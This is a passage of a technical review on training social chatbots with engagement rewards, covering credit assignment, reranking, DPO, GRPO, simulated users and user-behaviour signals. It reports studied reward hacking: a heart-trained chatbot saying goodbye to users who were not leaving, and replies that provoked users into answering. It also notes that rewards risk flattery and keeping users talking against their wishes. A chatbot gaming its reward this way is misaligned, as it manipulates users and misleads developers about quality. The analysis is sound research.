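The text-only results are mixed. They matter most for ordinary text chatbots, whose developers cannot see users' faces. On CANDOR, text-only training raised the share of people who would talk to the chatbot again by 4 points and the share of interesting replies from 9 to 18 percent, and replies remained almost as sensible. On SODA, it did slightly worse than the untrained model on both measures. On ESConv, it raised the share who would talk to the chatbot again by 14 points, but the share of sensible replies fell from 92 to 83 percent and the share of specific replies from 89 to 75 percent.

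The multimodal version scored higher than the untrained model on willingness to talk again in all three collections. The SODA gain was tiny, from 5.3 to 6.3 percent, although the paper marks it as statistically significant. On ESConv, which covers emotional support, the gain came with an even larger drop in sensible replies, from 92 to 77 percent.

Neither version clearly beat the original GELI. On CANDOR, the original did slightly better on willingness to talk again, while both new versions gave more sensible and specific replies. The main advantage of using o3-mini is that developers do not have to design a rule for facial expressions. The original GELI also improved on the untrained model in this second test, which makes its earlier gain more credible, but the researchers again ran each training procedure only once.

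The LLM-GELI reward models predicted conversation scores much more accurately than GELI, with squared errors of about 25 compared with 177. However, the researchers tested the new method on 40 conversations, while the older methods' figures match those from the 2024 test on 50, so the comparison may not use the same data. The text-only model's rewards were unrelated to whether the listener looked happy. According to the paper, small changes to the prompt can change the rewards considerably, so a team should check whether several wordings divide the score similarly.

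### Credit in simulated role-play

Some recent work on social conversation also uses language models to give the final score. In SOTOPIA, a simulated environment, two language models play characters with private goals, such as selling furniture above a certain price. GPT-4o then scores from 0 to 10 how well each character achieved its goal. These scores measure success in a task rather than a user's enjoyment, but they let researchers compare ways of assigning credit under controlled conditions.

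In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and mark every utterance from 0 to 1 for its contribution. An utterance's reward is its mark multiplied by the conversation's final score. If the replies to the rower received marks of 0.2, 0.3, 1, 0 and 0.8, their rewards would be 0.8, 1.2, 4, 0 and 3.2. These add up to 9.2, more than twice the user's score of 4, because the method does not require the rewards to add up to that score.

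Dropping that requirement seemed to help. The researchers trained a language model with four rules for assigning credit and tested it on 14 difficult scenarios.

| Rule for assigning credit | Goal score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.76 |
| Every utterance gets the full score | 5.61 |
| One chosen utterance gets the full score | 6.64 |
| Utterances share the score, adding up to the total | 6.74 |
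| Each utterance gets its own mark times the score | 7.21 |

Giving every turn equal credit made the model considerably worse. Dividing the score into shares that added up to the total gave no improvement, perhaps because a good utterance gets a smaller share when the conversation contains other good ones. Multiplying each utterance's mark by the final score has a different drawback. A perfect utterance in a conversation scored 1 gets less credit than a mediocre utterance marked 0.3 in a conversation scored 4.

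Yu and colleagues raised the score to 7.81 by also rewarding utterances that built the relationship or gained knowledge. When GPT-4o rated each utterance without seeing the rest of the conversation, the trained model scored 6.69, below its starting point. This supports waiting until a conversation ends before assigning credit, because a question that looks ordinary when the chatbot asks it may get the user talking.

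The full version scored 0.97 points higher than an earlier method in GPT-4o's ratings, but only 0.48 points higher in people's. Adding relationship and knowledge rewards accounted for 0.60 points of the gain in GPT-4o's ratings and only 0.09 points of the gain in people's. Because GPT-4o supplied the scores used in both training and testing, some of the improvement may reflect its own preferences.

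*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the ambiguity by simulating what might have happened without certain utterances. For the rower, the method would remove the octopus remark, have language models continue the conversation from the shortened history, and score the results. It would then repeat this with other combinations of replies. Each reply's credit is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much adding the reply raises the expected score, averaged over every order in which the replies could be added.

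In the paper's example, one character wants to finish a video game while a friend wants help with a speech. The expected score is 5 without any of the first character's four utterances and 8 with all of them. The Shapley values divide this 3-point difference among the utterances: 0.4 for stating the problem, 0.8 for a first offer to help, 1.5 for a more specific offer and 0.3 for closing the deal. The method then rescales these values to a range of 0 to 10, so the closing utterance gets 0 even though it raised the expected score slightly.

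The number of possible combinations of utterances doubles with each one added, from 32 for five utterances to more than a million for twenty. Feng and colleagues therefore sample at most 200 combinations per conversation and simulate two continuations for each. The simulations provide comparisons that real ratings cannot, but the simulated partners may not react as users would.

With GPT-4o as the partner on the difficult scenarios, SAVOIR scored 7.18, compared with 6.68 for the researchers' reproduction of Sotopia-RL. But Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL in that setting, which would leave SAVOIR almost no advantage. One control experiment is also hard to interpret. It used Shapley values without simulation and, as described, assigned the same value to every combination of utterances. That should leave it no way to tell utterances apart, yet it scored 6.96.

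Five expert annotators judged SAVOIR's division of credit fairer than Sotopia-RL's in 67 percent of comparisons and preferred Sotopia-RL's in 16 percent. The comparisons covered only 14 scenarios. They show that the credit looked reasonable to experts, but they don't show whether it matched what had pleased a user.

None of these dialogue studies compared dividing a conversation score with training a chatbot on human ratings of each turn. Those ratings may be affordable. GELI's reward models used about 30,000 turns, and Finch and colleagues' workers needed ten seconds per rating. At that pace, rating each turn once would take about 83 hours and cost $1,700 at $20 an hour, plus time to read the long conversations. A small team would probably do better to buy these ratings than to divide a conversation score.

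Dividing scores makes more sense for a company that already has hundreds of thousands of ratings from its own users, since outside readers are poor judges of what those users enjoy. After each conversation ends, the company could have a language model assign a reward to each reply, without requiring the rewards to add up to the conversation's score. Before training on these rewards, it should ask some users to mark the replies they liked and disliked, and check that the rewards agree with their marks.

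## Training the chatbot against the reward

Developers can use ratings or a reward model to choose among the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot, or to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The table orders the main methods by how much they usually change the chatbot.

| Method | What changes | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | Only which of several candidate replies the user sees | A reward model, and enough computing power to write several candidates for every reply | Trying out a new reward model, or improving a chatbot whose weights the team can't change |
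| Fine-tuning on the best replies | The weights, through imitation of high-scoring replies | A reward model while the team collects the data | Getting the benefit of reranking from a chatbot that writes only one reply per message |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | The weights, using stored preference pairs | Preference pairs and a frozen copy of the chatbot, but no reward model | Correcting a specific fault for which the team already has pairs |
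| Reinforcement learning | The weights, over many rounds of fresh replies | A reward model that stays accurate as the replies change, and the most computing power | Making larger changes, if the team can keep collecting labels |

The order is approximate, since a long DPO run can change a chatbot more than a short run of reinforcement learning.

### Reranking candidate replies

In best-of-4 sampling, the chatbot writes four candidate replies to each message, and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. A reply that the chatbot writes 1 percent of the time can reach users at most 4 percent of the time, because it has to be among the four candidates. So even if the reward model gives a bizarre reply a high score, users will rarely see it as long as the chatbot rarely writes it.

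The KL divergence measures the overall change. Rank every reply the chatbot might write to a message from the lowest score (*u* = 0) to the highest (*u* = 1). An ordinary reply is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of four has rank *u* with density 4*u*³. The divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 4u^3\ln(4u^3)\,du=\ln 4-\tfrac{3}{4}\approx 0.64$$

The change is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For *N* candidates, the formula is ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats as an upper limit. The actual change is smaller if candidates repeat. For example, if all four of a chatbot's candidates are "Oh no, I'm so sorry", the reward model has no alternatives to choose from.

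Generating extra candidate replies soon brings little benefit. When the reward model ranks the chatbot's replies, the best of four candidates falls on average at the 80th percentile, while the best of sixteen falls at the 94th and takes four times the computation.

### MILABOT's selection policies

In live conversations with Alexa users, Serban and colleagues tested several ways of learning to choose among candidate responses. Their chatbot, MILABOT, had 22 component models that proposed responses. A selection policy chose among these proposals unless one took priority, such as the answer to "What is your name?"

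The researchers first trained a network on about 200,000 crowdsourced labels to predict how appropriate a reply was, from 1 to 5. They kept it small because it had to score candidate replies within 150 milliseconds to avoid frustrating users. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with the labels.

They also trained a reward model on 4,340 conversations that Alexa users had scored. It used 23 features, such as the length of the reply and whether the user seemed confused, to predict the user's final score. Its predictions were barely better than guessing the average score every time, with a mean squared error of 0.96 instead of 0.99.

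The table shows the average user score for each policy in three successive A/B tests in the summer of 2017. All the learned policies started from the network trained on crowd labels.

| What the selection policy learned from | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a hand-written rule) | 2.86 | – | – |
| Crowd labels | 2.80 | – | – |
| The reward model's predictions | 2.74 | – | – |
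| Users' scores | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| The reward model's predictions, by the same method as users' scores | 2.84 | – | – |
| Simulated conversations | **3.15** | 2.92 | 3.06 |

To train the chatbot on users' scores, the researchers divided each recorded conversation's score equally among its turns. A reply got zero if the user's next message was negative. They then used REINFORCE, a method that made each reply more likely in proportion to its share of the score.

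After each reply, the simulation predicted only what kind of message the user would send next. The kind was defined by whether the message was, for example, a request or a greeting, whether it was positive or negative, and whether it was generic. The simulation then picked a recorded conversation that had reached a message of that kind, even if the subject was different. Rewards came from the predicted crowd labels. Serban and colleagues trained this policy with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each choice.

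Crowdworkers rated replies picked by the policy trained on crowd labels at 2.63 on average, compared with 2.25 for the hand-written rule. Alexa users' scores showed no detectable difference between the two, averaging 2.80 for the learned policy and 2.86 for the rule. However, with only about 200 users per policy, a difference of 0.2 points could have gone undetected.

The simulation-trained policy did significantly better than every other policy in the first test, but its lead over the policy trained on users' scores did not reappear in the two later tests. Pooling all three tests, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a difference of about 0.01 points between these two policies, with a margin of error of 0.13.

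The policy trained on users' scores mostly chose safe template replies, while the one trained in simulation more often chose facts and *Washington Post* readers' comments. Serban and colleagues suggest that these riskier replies suited the children who used Alexa during the summer holidays and did worse as the school year began, but random variation would explain the results just as well.

### What Yi and colleagues' evaluators contributed

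Yi and colleagues got most of their chatbot's improvement from reranking rather than fine-tuning. The table lists each version's human ratings, from 1 to 5, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with recorded replies. One of the versions uses reranking alone.

| Version | Coherence | Engagement | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 2.34 | 1.80 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.36 | 1.87 | 6.2 |
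| Reranked | 2.42 | 2.16 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuned and reranked | 2.55 | 2.31 | 12.2 |

Even the best version conversed poorly. In one of the paper's examples, the user says "movies", and the reply changes from "so do you" to "what actor".

The reranker's training makes it hard to tell how much the human labels helped. Yi and colleagues compared the candidates for each message in pairs and trained the reranker to use the evaluators' predictions to pick the one with the higher BLEU score against the recorded reply. If dull candidates had matched the recorded replies better, the reranker would have learned to prefer them. A reranker that added up the four predictions would have tested the labels more directly.

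The researchers also used BLEU to set the weight of the evaluators' predictions in the training loss during fine-tuning. They chose 10 because it produced the best score. Another weight might have made the replies more engaging but less like the recorded ones.

Word choice also posed a technical problem. The chatbot either picks a word or doesn't, so the researchers could not calculate how a slightly different probability would have changed the score. They got round this by giving the evaluators a weighted blend of all the words the chatbot might have picked. But the evaluators had been trained on real sentences, so their scores for these blends may have been poor guidance.

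### Fine-tuning on the best replies

Reranking adds computation to every reply. Developers can do that extra computation just once by generating several replies to each stored message, keeping the best, and training the chatbot to imitate it. This method, called rejection sampling, uses the same training code as ordinary imitation.

If the chatbot imitated the selected replies perfectly, a single reply from it would match the best of 4 from the original chatbot after one round of best-of-4 training, the best of 16 after two rounds, and the best of 64 after three. Each round also selects more strongly for replies that the reward model mistakenly scores too high.

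A larger model can write the replies instead of the chatbot, so the chatbot can learn replies it would almost never have produced itself.

### Preference optimisation

DPO trains directly on preference pairs. Rearranging the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective shows that, for the ideal policy, a reply's reward equals β times the logarithm of the change in its probability, plus a constant that is the same for every reply to that message. The constant cancels when two replies are compared, so developers can put the probability changes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

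$$\text{loss}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *y*_c is the chosen reply and *y*_r the rejected one. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the chosen reply's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss falls to 0.626 when β is 0.1.

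The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would also fall to 0.626 if the chosen reply became half as likely and the rejected reply an eighth as likely, even though the chatbot would then be less likely to write either. DPO's other weakness is that the pairs may contain replies from an older chatbot, whose faults differ from the current one's. Online DPO addresses this by having the current chatbot write new replies during training and using a reward model to label the pairs.

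### Reinforcement learning with groups of replies

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several fresh replies to the same message.

1. The chatbot writes a group of replies, and the reward model scores them.
2. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the reply's advantage.
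3. Training makes the words of replies with positive advantages more likely and those of replies with negative advantages less likely.
4. The updated chatbot writes new replies, and the process repeats.

Suppose four replies score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the last reply more likely and the first two less likely, while the third reply contributes no update.

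Subtracting the mean suits preference models, whose scores are not comparable between conversations. If a long conversation lowers all four scores by 10, the advantages stay the same. But dividing by the standard deviation makes tiny and possibly meaningless differences affect training as much as large ones. Scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06 give exactly the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6. Meta chooses conversations where the scores vary widely, which should reduce this problem.

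GRPO also limits how much one batch of replies can change the policy. Once a word's probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20 percent, since the chatbot wrote the reply, a positive advantage no longer raises it. GRPO takes this limit from an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the expected reward instead of using the group's average.

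### How Meta combines the methods

Nie and colleagues use three of these methods for each new version of Meta's social chatbots, starting from the language model Llama 3.1 70B.

1. **Rejection sampling.** For each recent conversation, Meta picks the most suitable of its models to write the candidates. The choice includes models with 405 billion parameters, although Meta deploys only the smaller ones. It rebuilds this dataset for every version.
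2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Meta trains the 70-billion-parameter model to imitate the selected replies, along with safety examples, corrections for known faults and Llama's own training data.
3. **DPO.** A small set of preference pairs provides what Nie and colleagues call a "patch" for urgent problems of safety and style.
4. **Online reinforcement learning.** The chatbot writes new replies to stored conversations, and training raises their predicted rewards. The reference model for the KL penalty is a moving average of earlier checkpoints, so the penalty restrains how fast the chatbot changes more than how far it eventually moves.

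The Llama data in steps 2 and 3 was meant to preserve general abilities, but it only partly did so. Version 7 scored 50.5 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0 percent for the standard Llama model. The chatbots also sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Meta reduced these loops by 58 percent in live conversations, partly by excluding the end-of-reply marker from the DPO losses and partly by penalising long replies in reinforcement learning.

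Meta used A/B tests to compare two choices in the last step. It measured engagement breadth (how regularly users engage) and depth (how much they do when they engage).

The first test started from the same checkpoint and compared training on stored conversations from the latest chatbot with training on those from earlier versions. The latest conversations gave 10.6 percent more depth and 1.6 percent more breadth. Stored conversations contain the chatbot's own earlier replies, so training on older conversations teaches it to continue from things it would no longer say. But newer conversations also reflect what users currently want to talk about, which may account for some of the gain.

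In the second test, GRPO gave 1.52 percent more breadth than online DPO. Nie and colleagues think this is because GRPO uses the scores of all the replies. From the group scored 1, 2, 3 and 6, online DPO might use only the replies scored 1 and 6. The gain in breadth was about the same as the gain from newer conversations, but they report no depth figure for this test, so the overall effects of the two changes are hard to compare.

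### One reply at a time or whole conversations

Meta's reinforcement learning method holds each stored conversation fixed and trains the chatbot to produce only the next reply. No program has to simulate the user, but the method has two drawbacks.

The first is that the chatbot gets no credit for how its reply affects the rest of the conversation. When the rower mentions blisters, asking "What made you take it up?" may look less impressive than a paragraph of advice but lead to a better conversation. Training on single replies rewards the question only if the reward model has already learned that such questions improve what follows.

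The chatbot also tends to copy the style of the earlier messages in a conversation, which it did not write in their current form. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the replies before scoring them, so the reward model could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to emojis in the stored conversations, though the reward model may also have favoured a cheerful tone, which often comes with emojis. Meta now cleans up repetitive phrases and broken formatting in both the conversations and the training replies, which cut repetitive phrases by 60 percent in live use.

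Recent projects avoid both drawbacks by having a language model simulate the user. The chatbot and the simulated user hold several complete conversations from the same starting point, and GRPO compares their rewards. *MIMESIS* (2026) does this with a simulator that stays fixed during training. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) rewards the chatbot with the average rating across a conversation's turns. *EIBench* (2026) points out that standard GRPO gives every turn the same credit for the final result, so the problem of dividing credit returns. *EIBench* adds a reward for each turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage.

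In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot to comfort simulated users. Each user had a personality, a background and a hidden intention, and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The final score was the reward. The best version, which used PPO and wrote out its reasoning before each reply, raised the average final score from 13.3 to 79.2. In casual chat, which was not part of its training, the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1.

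Versions that did not reason before replying tended to settle on generic reassurance such as "I'm here for you", so rewarding whole conversations is not enough to prevent dull replies. Chatbots trained with more demanding simulated users did worse than the others, even when tested on equally demanding users, perhaps because they rarely received enough positive feedback to learn what worked.

The same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing, so these gains may depend on how that model reacts. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) show how serious this dependence can be in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained an assistant with 3 billion parameters on simulated conversations of up to five exchanges. Two language models scored each conversation as a whole. One user simulator was a language model told to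 act like a user, and another was fine-tuned on what real people had written to ChatGPT models.

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the same simulator played the user. But when 283 people tried the assistants on writing tasks, they preferred this trained version to the original 50.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58.1 percent of the time.

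Role-playing models are unusually cooperative, and Suh and colleagues found that these models almost never end a conversation. This would be a particular problem for a social chatbot, because it cannot learn that it has become boring from a simulated user who never leaves.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on single replies to real stored conversations, using the same judges and method. On a benchmark drawn from real conversations, it beat the assistants trained with role-playing simulators in 57 to 63 percent of comparisons and tied with the one trained with the more realistic simulator. The benchmark favours single-reply training, since it tests only one reply to a fixed conversation. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the realistic simulator was ahead of the single-reply assistant by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100, depending on who played the user. The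 study's human participants did not compare these two assistants.

Training on whole conversations therefore seems worthwhile only with a realistic simulator, and building one takes many messages from real users. A team without those messages would probably do better to train on single replies, using conversations from its latest chatbot.

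## Using user behaviour as the measure of engagement

Real users show how engaged they are without being paid to, through whether they send another message, return the next day, tap a heart or ask for a different reply. For *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues had 50 million partial conversations with this kind of evidence, over 300 times as many examples as Yi and colleagues' crowdworkers labelled. The conversations came from Chai, an app where people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters.

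Behavioural data also comes from the users the chatbot is meant to please. Outside readers often misjudge what a user enjoyed, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that trained annotators follow guidelines that may not match users' priorities. However, raters at least answer a question that the developers chose, while a user's action can have many causes besides enjoyment.

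### What else could cause each signal

| Signal | What developers hope it means | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A long conversation | The user is enjoying it | The chatbot misunderstands, provokes an argument or keeps asking questions |
| A return visit | The user wants more | Habit, a notification, a new feature or having nobody else to talk to |
| A heart or thumbs-up | The user liked the reply | Politeness at the end of a chat, or a reply that flattered the user |
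| A cheerful message | The reply pleased the user | The user was already in a good mood, or the subject is a happy one |

The signals can also be missing when the chatbot has done well. A user who gets good advice about blisters may stop chatting and go rowing, and someone the chatbot comforts after a death will probably still write sad messages.

When Irvine and colleagues delayed every reply by one second, conversations became 3 percent shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6 percent shorter. A chatbot that writes better replies more slowly could therefore look less engaging.

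As with ratings, random assignment in an A/B test cancels out differences in users' moods and free time, but not what the chatbot itself causes, such as arguments. Training on recorded behaviour is harder because the replies weren't assigned at random. If cheerful users send more hearts, a reward model can predict hearts from signs that a user is cheerful, regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

### Learning from laughter and sentiment

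An early attempt to train chatbots on user behaviour had mixed results. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) used about 45,000 exchanges from online chats between people and a varied set of chatbots. The researchers trained new chatbots only on these stored exchanges, a method called offline reinforcement learning, so that they could check what the chatbots had learned before any user talked to them.

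Users could vote each reply up or down but seldom did. The researchers therefore calculated 30 possible rewards from the conversations, such as whether the user laughed, and looked for those that were higher for upvoted replies. Conversation length was not higher for these replies, nor was specificity, which Google's researchers had used to discourage dull replies.

A chatbot that learns offline cannot try a new reply and see how the user responds, so it may greatly overestimate the reward for replies that are rare in its data. One chatbot rewarded for asking questions produced nonsense such as "where did you say to me?" Jaques and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a KL penalty and using the lowest of several estimates of future reward.

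In the final test, 80 crowdworkers chatted with the chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales. The best-rated chatbot trained on the combined rewards scored 12.2 in total, against 16.0 for the original. Yet people gave the trained chatbot more of the positive cues that training had rewarded. The version that received the most positive cues scored even lower, at 11.3. The trained chatbots repeated themselves more, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the small dataset.

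They also trained chatbots on one reward at a time and concluded that cues in users' messages worked better than votes. The evidence for this is weak, because the chatbot trained on users' sentiment scored 2.60 for quality and the one trained on votes scored 2.53, each with a margin of error of about 0.5. The chatbot penalised for repetition had the highest total score, 15.5, and that penalty requires no feedback from users.

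### Longer conversations and returning users

Irvine and colleagues had far more data and a simpler method. They trained a small reward model to predict what users would do after a reply, then used it to pick the best of four candidate replies from a chatbot with 6 billion parameters.

They compared three definitions of a good reply. The first required the user to send more messages afterwards. The second required the user not to press the button for an alternative reply, which they call a retry. The third and strictest required both. They tested each version of the chatbot on a separate group of new users for 30 days, and the table shows the improvement over the same chatbot without a reward model.

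| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on whether users came back. Choosing among these versions by conversation length alone would therefore have selected the one that retained the fewest users. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12 and 25 percent is probably real, but the gap between 25 and 30 percent could be chance.

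The abstract is misleading when it says that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent, "which translates to" more than 30 percent better retention. The version that improved retention by 30 percent lengthened conversations by only 17 percent. The paper also still has "X%" in place of some results, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

The experiments show why plentiful data is attractive. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added only about 5.

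Explicit ratings helped less. Chai asked users to rate 5 percent of replies, and 84 percent of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. Choosing replies that the reward model predicted would get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1 percent, which could be chance, while choosing those predicted to get at least three stars lengthened them by 10 percent. Avoiding bad replies may therefore matter more than finding excellent ones, at least for conversation length.

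When the reward is a prediction of whether the conversation will continue, the last replies in every conversation count as failures, even if the final one is "Good night, sleep well!" to a tired user. Training a chatbot to maximise this reward could therefore teach it to keep users talking when they want to leave.

### What makes people reply

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) examined how chatbots behave when their replies are chosen to elicit different signals from users. They trained a separate classifier to predict each signal, using 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot had given to the public. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies to each message, and a classifier chose one.

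Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost. A language model labelled whether the replies were controversial, unfriendly or off-topic, and the researchers found that its labels matched experts' labels more than 90 percent of the time.

| What the classifier predicted | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
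|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% | 11.5% |
| The user replies at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 15% |
| The user writes at least 5 words, with positive sentiment | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 11% |
| The user writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 12% |

Choosing replies that were likely to get any answer made the chatbot more controversial, and people did not like its replies more. Pang and colleagues suggest the chatbot may have been provoking users into answering. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful answer halved the share of controversial replies, and people preferred the results.

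The percentages appear to come from about 200 replies per version, so the rise in unfriendly replies from 9 to 12.5 percent amounts to only about seven replies. The fall in controversial replies from 17 to 8.5 percent is more convincing. But a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

The evidence against using conversation length as a measure of engagement is fairly consistent across these studies. Length was no higher for replies that users upvoted, the reward model that increased it most improved retention least, and aiming for further replies from users did not produce chatbot replies that people preferred. Positive reactions look like a better measure, but they also have weaknesses, as Meta found when it trained a chatbot to earn hearts.

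### Training Meta AI to earn hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart. They do this for only about 0.1 percent of replies, but Meta AI has so many users that the hearts still provide plenty of data.

Han and colleagues chose hearts after testing how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions each predicted retention, meaning that a user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. Their analysis controlled for factors such as how many messages the user had sent on the first day. Hearts had the strongest positive link with retention, followed by thumbs-up, while thumbs-down had a negative link. People who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back, so these results do not show that earning more hearts makes people return.

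The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, each labelled by whether it had received a heart. They raised the share of replies with hearts to 10 percent so that the model had enough of them to learn from. A heart is fairly clear praise, but a missing heart is very weak evidence that a reply was bad, because most good replies never get one.

To check the reward model, Meta used it to score replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 messages. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in live A/B tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. The result shows that the reward model could predict hearts for versions that had not been trained to earn them, but leaves open whether its scores would stay reliable once a chatbot was trained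 to raise those scores.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts. In training, the researchers repeatedly generated four replies, selected the best and updated the chatbot, with a KL penalty. After training, each version answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

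| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

These are relative changes to a very small number: hearts per million replies rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 with the lower weight and to 1,280 with the higher one. The 28 percent gain is much larger than chance would be likely to produce. The 9.7 percent gain is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one user can send many and may leave hearts often.

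The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their average length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model distinguished poorly between factual and false replies, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style. It also tended to score justified refusals low, and both versions trained on hearts scored lower on safety than the baseline.

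### Why the chatbot said goodbye

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The user's decision to leave caused both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model learned only that the two occurred together. The chatbot could then raise its score by saying goodbye to people who were not leaving.

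In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the higher-weight version answered "Bye!" in every turn. Han and colleagues found that the chatbot said goodbye like this most often when the user's message was unclear.

They found such obvious reward hacking only in the version with the higher weight. The change in the other version was not easy to see in individual conversations, but that version had already nearly tripled its use of "bye", and both versions ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

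The extra goodbyes probably explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. With the higher weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If each of those replies was twice as likely to get a heart as an average reply, they would have raised the heart rate by about 2 percent, but it rose by 28 percent. The rest must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone or a broader habit of closing conversations. Filtering out the word "bye" would therefore not affect most of the behaviour that earned hearts.

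Han and colleagues chose hearts because they are linked with retention, but for the trained versions they report the change in hearts and not the change in retention. A chatbot that ends conversations early might get more hearts but lose users. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but discourage one in reply to a greeting.

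Hearts and conversation length therefore have opposite faults, because training on hearts rewards farewells while training on whether the user continues penalizes them. A team that tracks both would notice a chatbot that was improving on one measure while getting worse on the other.

### User signals for selecting data

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five of the many behavioural signals from users of Meta's social chatbots: whether the user would continue within ten minutes, leave a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down or write feedback about the reply. They kept only the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up, which proved the most consistent and reliable.

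Those two measures agreed closely with the reward model trained on annotators' preferences between versions of the chatbot. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made the measures unsafe to use directly as rewards.

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows. The model then favours long answers over questions.
- **Endings.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. The model learns to reward flattery and farewells.
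- **Different rates for different activities.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between activities such as romantic role-play and making images. The model can predict reactions by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
- **Earlier turns.** A user who was already happy is likely to react well to the next reply too, so the model pays too much attention to the mood of the conversation.

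Meta uses the predictions as extra scores when it ranks candidate replies for the chatbot to imitate. It decided not to use them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because of these biases and partly because one version had done poorly in live tests.

Ranking replies to the same message deals with some of these biases better than others. If a romantic conversation raises the predicted chance of a thumbs-up for every candidate, the order stays the same. But ranking does not remove the bias towards endings, because that bias favours a candidate that says goodbye over one that asks a question. It also does not remove the bias against clarifying questions.

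Selecting data is safer mainly because, like reranking, it limits how far the chatbot can change at once, but this protection weakens with each round. The Meta AI experiment also picked the best of four replies at each step, but over roughly 10,000 training steps the chatbot still learned to say goodbye.

### Feedback in users' own words

Users also give feedback on a reply in their next message, by complaining, rephrasing the question or asking for more detail. This feedback is much more informative than a heart reaction. For example, "shorter, please, and stop calling me buddy" identifies two faults and how to fix them.

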